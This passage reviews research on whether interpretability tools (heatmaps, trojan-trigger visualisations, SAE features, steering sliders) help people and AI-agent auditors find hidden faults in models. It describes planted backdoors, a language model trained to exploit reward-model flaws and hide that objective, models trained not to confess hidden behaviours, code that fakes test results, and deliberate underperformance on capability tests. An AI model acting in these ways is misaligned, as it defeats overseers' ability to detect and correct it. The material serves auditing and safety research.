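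One possible remedy is to tell people about the limits of what they are seeing. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK. Each person judged 15 predictions about whether a skin mark was cancerous. Every prediction came with a reliability score and a saliency heatmap. Before starting, people saw one of five introductions, one of which showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same skin could change the prediction considerably.

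Ventura and colleagues had expected this introduction to produce the best match between people's trust and the model's performance. It was the only introduction that reliably affected the match, and only when people rated individual predictions. Which 15 cases people saw mattered substantially more than the introduction. Practice didn't help either, perhaps because nobody told participants which predictions were correct. For the same reason, an overseer who reads hundreds of attribution graphs may not improve if she never learns whether her conclusions were right.

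Another remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice. An interface for attribution graphs could have the overseer predict the effect of an intervention before showing the result. This would also give her the feedback that the participants in the skin study lacked. Karny and colleagues suggest adding a similar feature to their sunburst.

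Measures like these need to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, not just make them more suspicious. For example, an overseer judges 100 answers, of which 50 are right. She accepts 35 of the right answers and rejects 25 of the wrong ones, so 60 of her verdicts are correct. After a warning, she accepts 25 right answers and rejects 35 wrong ones, so 60 of her verdicts are still correct. She accepts ten fewer wrong answers but also ten fewer right ones. That trade may be worthwhile, but she is no better at telling them apart. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong advice but did not get better at deciding when to rely on it.

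Showing people a prediction's uncertainty has had mixed results. Marusich and colleagues report that it improved people's decisions in one of their earlier experiments. But Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy without making their decisions more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a separate warning for unusual inputs that readers would see before the explanation could reassure them.

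Users may dislike the measures that work. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them from following wrong advice. A developer who chose between these designs by user preference would probably have rejected the most effective ones.

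## Do these displays help people find hidden faults in a model?

A researcher can test whether a display helps people find faults in a model by planting a fault, showing people the display and counting how many find the fault. The researcher knows what the planted fault is, which is rarely possible with faults that arise by accident. Ratings of trust and confidence can't show whether people notice what is wrong with a model.

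A fair test needs a group without the display and some models with no fault. Suppose 60% of people with a display call a faulty model faulty, but 55% of them also call a sound model faulty. Then the display has mostly made them suspicious.

### Checking a suspected fault and finding an unknown one

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this kind with heatmaps in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures that showed every bird against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the background, and could sort animal-free pictures of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. The researchers' measurements indicated that the heatmaps emphasised the background.

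The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the backgrounds of the photographs. Most testers said the faulty model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. Testers rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

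Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a group that saw no explanations. They also warned only some of their 200 participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue. Besides heatmaps, they tested lists of the training examples that had most influenced a prediction, and scores for how much a prediction depended on a concept named in advance. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale.

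| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale. The heatmaps may have raised some doubts, but they didn't lead people to reject the model. The median fell below 3 only when people had both a warning and concept scores. Concept scores require someone to name the cue first, so they can only help people check a suspicion they already have.

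Heatmaps have a similar limitation because they can only colour what is in the picture. If a cue appears in one image in 3,000, an overseer who studies heatmaps for 500 random images has about a 15% chance of seeing it even once.

Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. The researchers used dog photographs that had a small text tag, and scored how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Heatmaps from models that relied on the tag scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method, while those from models that ignored it scored between 0.73 and 0.81. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

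A simpler way to check a suspected cue, without any heatmap, is to add it to images that lack it and count how often the prediction switches to the class associated with the cue. Adebayo and colleagues did this to confirm that their faulty models relied on the cue, and the prediction switched more than 85% of the time. An overseer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital's tag on X-rays could run the same test.

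Contrary to their conclusion, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect cues nobody has named in advance. But the paper proposes a way to score explanation methods, so it doesn't show that people would find the cues.

### Pictures of planted triggers

Synthetic images might be better for finding unknown faults, because an algorithm can produce patterns that the overseer's own photographs lack. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this with trojans, planted faults that make a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger is present.

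They planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50. Four were triggered by a small patch. For example, a smiley face anywhere in a photograph made the network label it "bullfrog". Another four were triggered by an ordinary object, such as a fork, which made the network label the image "cicada". The other four were triggered by a visual style, such as a wood-grain texture applied to the whole image.

For each trojan, each of nine methods produced ten pictures of what the trigger might be. Participants looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people saw each method's pictures, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine. The table shows their average success rates for each kind of trigger.

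| Pictures | Patches | Objects | Styles | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard feature visualisation, internal units | 11% | 7% | 18% | 12% |
| Standard feature visualisation, output unit | 12% | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| Images drawn by a small second network, internal units | 29% | 33% | 10% | 24% |
| Images drawn by a small second network, output unit | 62% | 45% | 6% | 37% |
| TABOR, a method for reconstructing triggers | 20% | 9% | 27% | 18% |
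| Patches optimised pixel by pixel to fool the network | 48% | 25% | 18% | 30% |
| Patches made by adjusting an image generator's internal values | 51% | 80% | 12% | 47% |
| Patches from a retrained image generator | 42% | 71% | 13% | 42% |
| Real images that resemble such patches to the network | 29% | 77% | 10% | 39% |
| All nine kinds together | 58% | 81% | 8% | 49% |

The standard feature visualisations, made with the approach of Olah and colleagues, did no better than guessing. The best methods search for something that fools the network when pasted into a photograph, which is close to what a trigger does. Seeing all nine kinds of picture gave the highest average, but not one clearly better than that of the best single method.

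When the small second network produced the pictures, those of internal units did worse than those of the output unit for the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that several units together recognise a trigger, and that pictures of single units add distracting patterns. An overseer who browses individual units may have the same difficulty.

Some pictures misled people into doing worse than if they had guessed. Patches made by adjusting the image generator's internal values let 98% of people identify the fork, but only 1% identified it from the retrained generator's patches, far below the 12.5% expected from guessing. An overseer who had only the second set would have no way of knowing that it was misleading.

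The study also tested 16 kinds of heatmap on images that already contained a patch. Most marked the patch's location little or no better than a simple program that outlines edges. This comparison involved no people, but it gives little reason to expect that heatmaps would have helped them.

All these methods had help that a real overseer would lack. The researchers set each method to investigate a known wrong answer, and participants knew there was a trigger and chose from eight options. ResNet-50 has 1,000 possible answers, so an auditor who didn't already suspect a particular answer would have to study 1,000 sets of pictures and decide which looked wrong. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly, so trojans may be much easier to find than real faults.

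*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an improved image generator that beat the 49% record on the same test. Competitors also tried to identify four secret triggers, all ordinary objects, using any method they liked. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three and one named only the spoon.

One of the two perfect entries used no pictures. It listed words, such as "carrot", for the concepts that affected the tampered network more than an untampered one. This is an effective way to suggest possible faults, but the automatic version needs an untampered network for comparison. No method in either study reliably helped people find the styles.

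### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on a language model. Developers often train such models with a reward model, which automatically scores the answers. The researchers taught their model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. They also trained it to hide this objective.

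Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. The three with fuller access found the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes this result as three successes out of four.

The successful teams' methods included SAE features, searches of the training data and prompts designed to draw out what the model had learned. These methods can support one another. For example, if a team finds a feature that seems to concern flaws in reward models, it can search the training data for a document that confirms the suspicion.

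It is hard to tell how much the SAE features helped, because every team that had them also had the training data, and the team that failed had neither. The experiment supports giving auditors fuller access, but it doesn't show that a team with only a feature dashboard would have succeeded. Even the support for fuller access comes from a single failure. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access.

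Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 exercise in which human teams looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The teams could not identify these models through conversation alone.

### When AI agents use the tools

The same people can't repeat such an exercise, because they already know the answer. Later studies have therefore often used AI agents as auditors. This lets researchers compare many tools, but it provides only indirect evidence about what would help people.

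Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or flattering the user. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

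The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools helped it question the model in unusual ways. With one tool, a second AI model wrote the beginnings of many different texts, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Similar tools made the model write the user's next message (53.2%) or continue a partly written answer (51.6%).

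Tools for looking inside the model were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model to investigate, made little difference on another type, and slightly lowered it on the two types trained more strongly against confessing. SAE features gave little benefit on any of the four types.

SAE features did help the agent in some cases. When the behaviour was scepticism about proposed AI regulation, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 attempts on one model using conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 with SAE features, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about those subjects. Two of the questioning tools did better, with 15 successes each.

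In another case, the model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The SAE display included a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating, so a feature label can direct an investigator to a relevant subject without revealing what the model does wrong there.

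Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) compared internal tools with questioning more directly in *Pando*. They trained models to follow a hidden decision rule, for example about which cars to buy, and controlled whether each model explained itself honestly, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were honest, questioning matched or beat every internal tool. Most of the internal tools failed even when the explanations were missing or misleading, but the researchers single out gradient-based attribution, the family of methods behind many heatmaps, as useful in those cases.

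This benchmark uses a form of forward simulation with AI agents in place of people. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), one agent sees ten of the model's decisions along with a tool's output and writes a rule. A second agent uses the rule to predict the model's decisions in 90 new cases. A researcher could run the same test with people writing the rules.

The poor results for SAEs may be partly due to how the researchers used them. *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, a personal account by one of the benchmark's authors, says the team did not adapt the SAEs or circuit tools to the altered models, mainly because of the cost. The author still considers the benchmark a useful minimum standard, because a method that can't beat questioning on these models is probably not ready for real audits.

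Tools that describe activations in sentences may be more promising. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations and tested it on models that kept a secret. On a task where the secret was a forbidden word, it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal tool. On another task, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. In the comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, it was one of the two best internal tools and found the scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 attempts.

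The way researchers plant a fault also affects the results. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also finds that the training method strongly affects how interpretable such models are. A display that works well on one planted fault may therefore fail on another, or on a fault nobody planted.

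### Does changing the model help more than looking at it?

An overseer who can change a feature and watch the result does not have to rely on the feature's label. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) observed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers who could do this as they investigated mistakes by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written over a photograph caused the wrong answer. In the other, the model gave women lower-status job titles than men.

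Participants first saw a list of the SAE features that had contributed most to the answer, with example images and descriptions. They then got a slider for each feature. If a feature's activation is *a* and the slider is at *m*, the new activation is:

a′ = a(1 + m)

The slider switches the feature off at −1, changes nothing at 0 and doubles its activation at 1. For example, participants could switch off a feature labelled "woman" and see whether the model's answer changed from "nurse" to "doctor".

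When the eight participants could only look, they all tried to connect features with the wrong answer. Once they had the sliders, all eight tested at least one possible cause by changing a feature. Six said beforehand what they expected, and the other two moved sliders until something worked.

Their reasons for trusting the explanations also seemed to change. Before steering, two participants expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded. The model's response is a better reason for trust than plausibility, but it also needs careful interpretation.

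Seven participants mainly suppressed features they suspected. If switching off a text feature corrects the answer, that is reasonable evidence that the text caused the mistake. Two participants also amplified features for the right answer, such as "banana". This can produce the right answer without revealing why the original one was wrong. Labarta and colleagues think their tool may have encouraged suppression, because it ranked features by how much they contributed to the wrong answer.

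All eight participants corrected the answers in both tasks, after an average of 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second. One succeeded in the first task without working out that the written words were the problem, so people can correct an answer without finding the fault. These results don't show that people with sliders would find faults that others miss.

The tasks were also easy. Participants saw the correct label beside each image, so they knew when the model was wrong, and they could plainly see the writing. One participant wanted a problem that they could not solve "on their own". Everyone used the list before the sliders, and no group continued without sliders for comparison, so practice may explain part of the change in their reasoning. The interviews are good evidence of how people use such a tool, but they can't measure how much it helps.

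Even the slider confused people. Only one participant understood that it scaled a feature's activation. Most of the others thought it adjusted the model's weights, and one thought it retrained the model. Either misunderstanding might lead someone to believe they had permanently repaired the model, when they had only changed its response to one image.

Steering can also create false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent a tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Another kind of steering, based on activations from prompts that led models to confess, was one of the two most useful internal tools. Whether changing a model helps depends on what the investigator changes and how they check the result.

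Three interview participants worried that changing one feature would affect others, and two worried that strong changes would make the model worse overall. Three pointed out that correcting a few images doesn't show that the correction works in general.

Suppose a model misclassifies 30 of 1,000 photographs because of writing in them, and switching off a text feature corrects all 30. If the feature also helps the model recognise shop signs and book covers, switching it off might make 50 other answers wrong. The model would then make 20 more mistakes overall, but someone who checked only the original 30 photographs would think the repair had worked. One participant suggested that the tool should show a score for the whole model after each change, so that users could see whether a local correction causes errors elsewhere.
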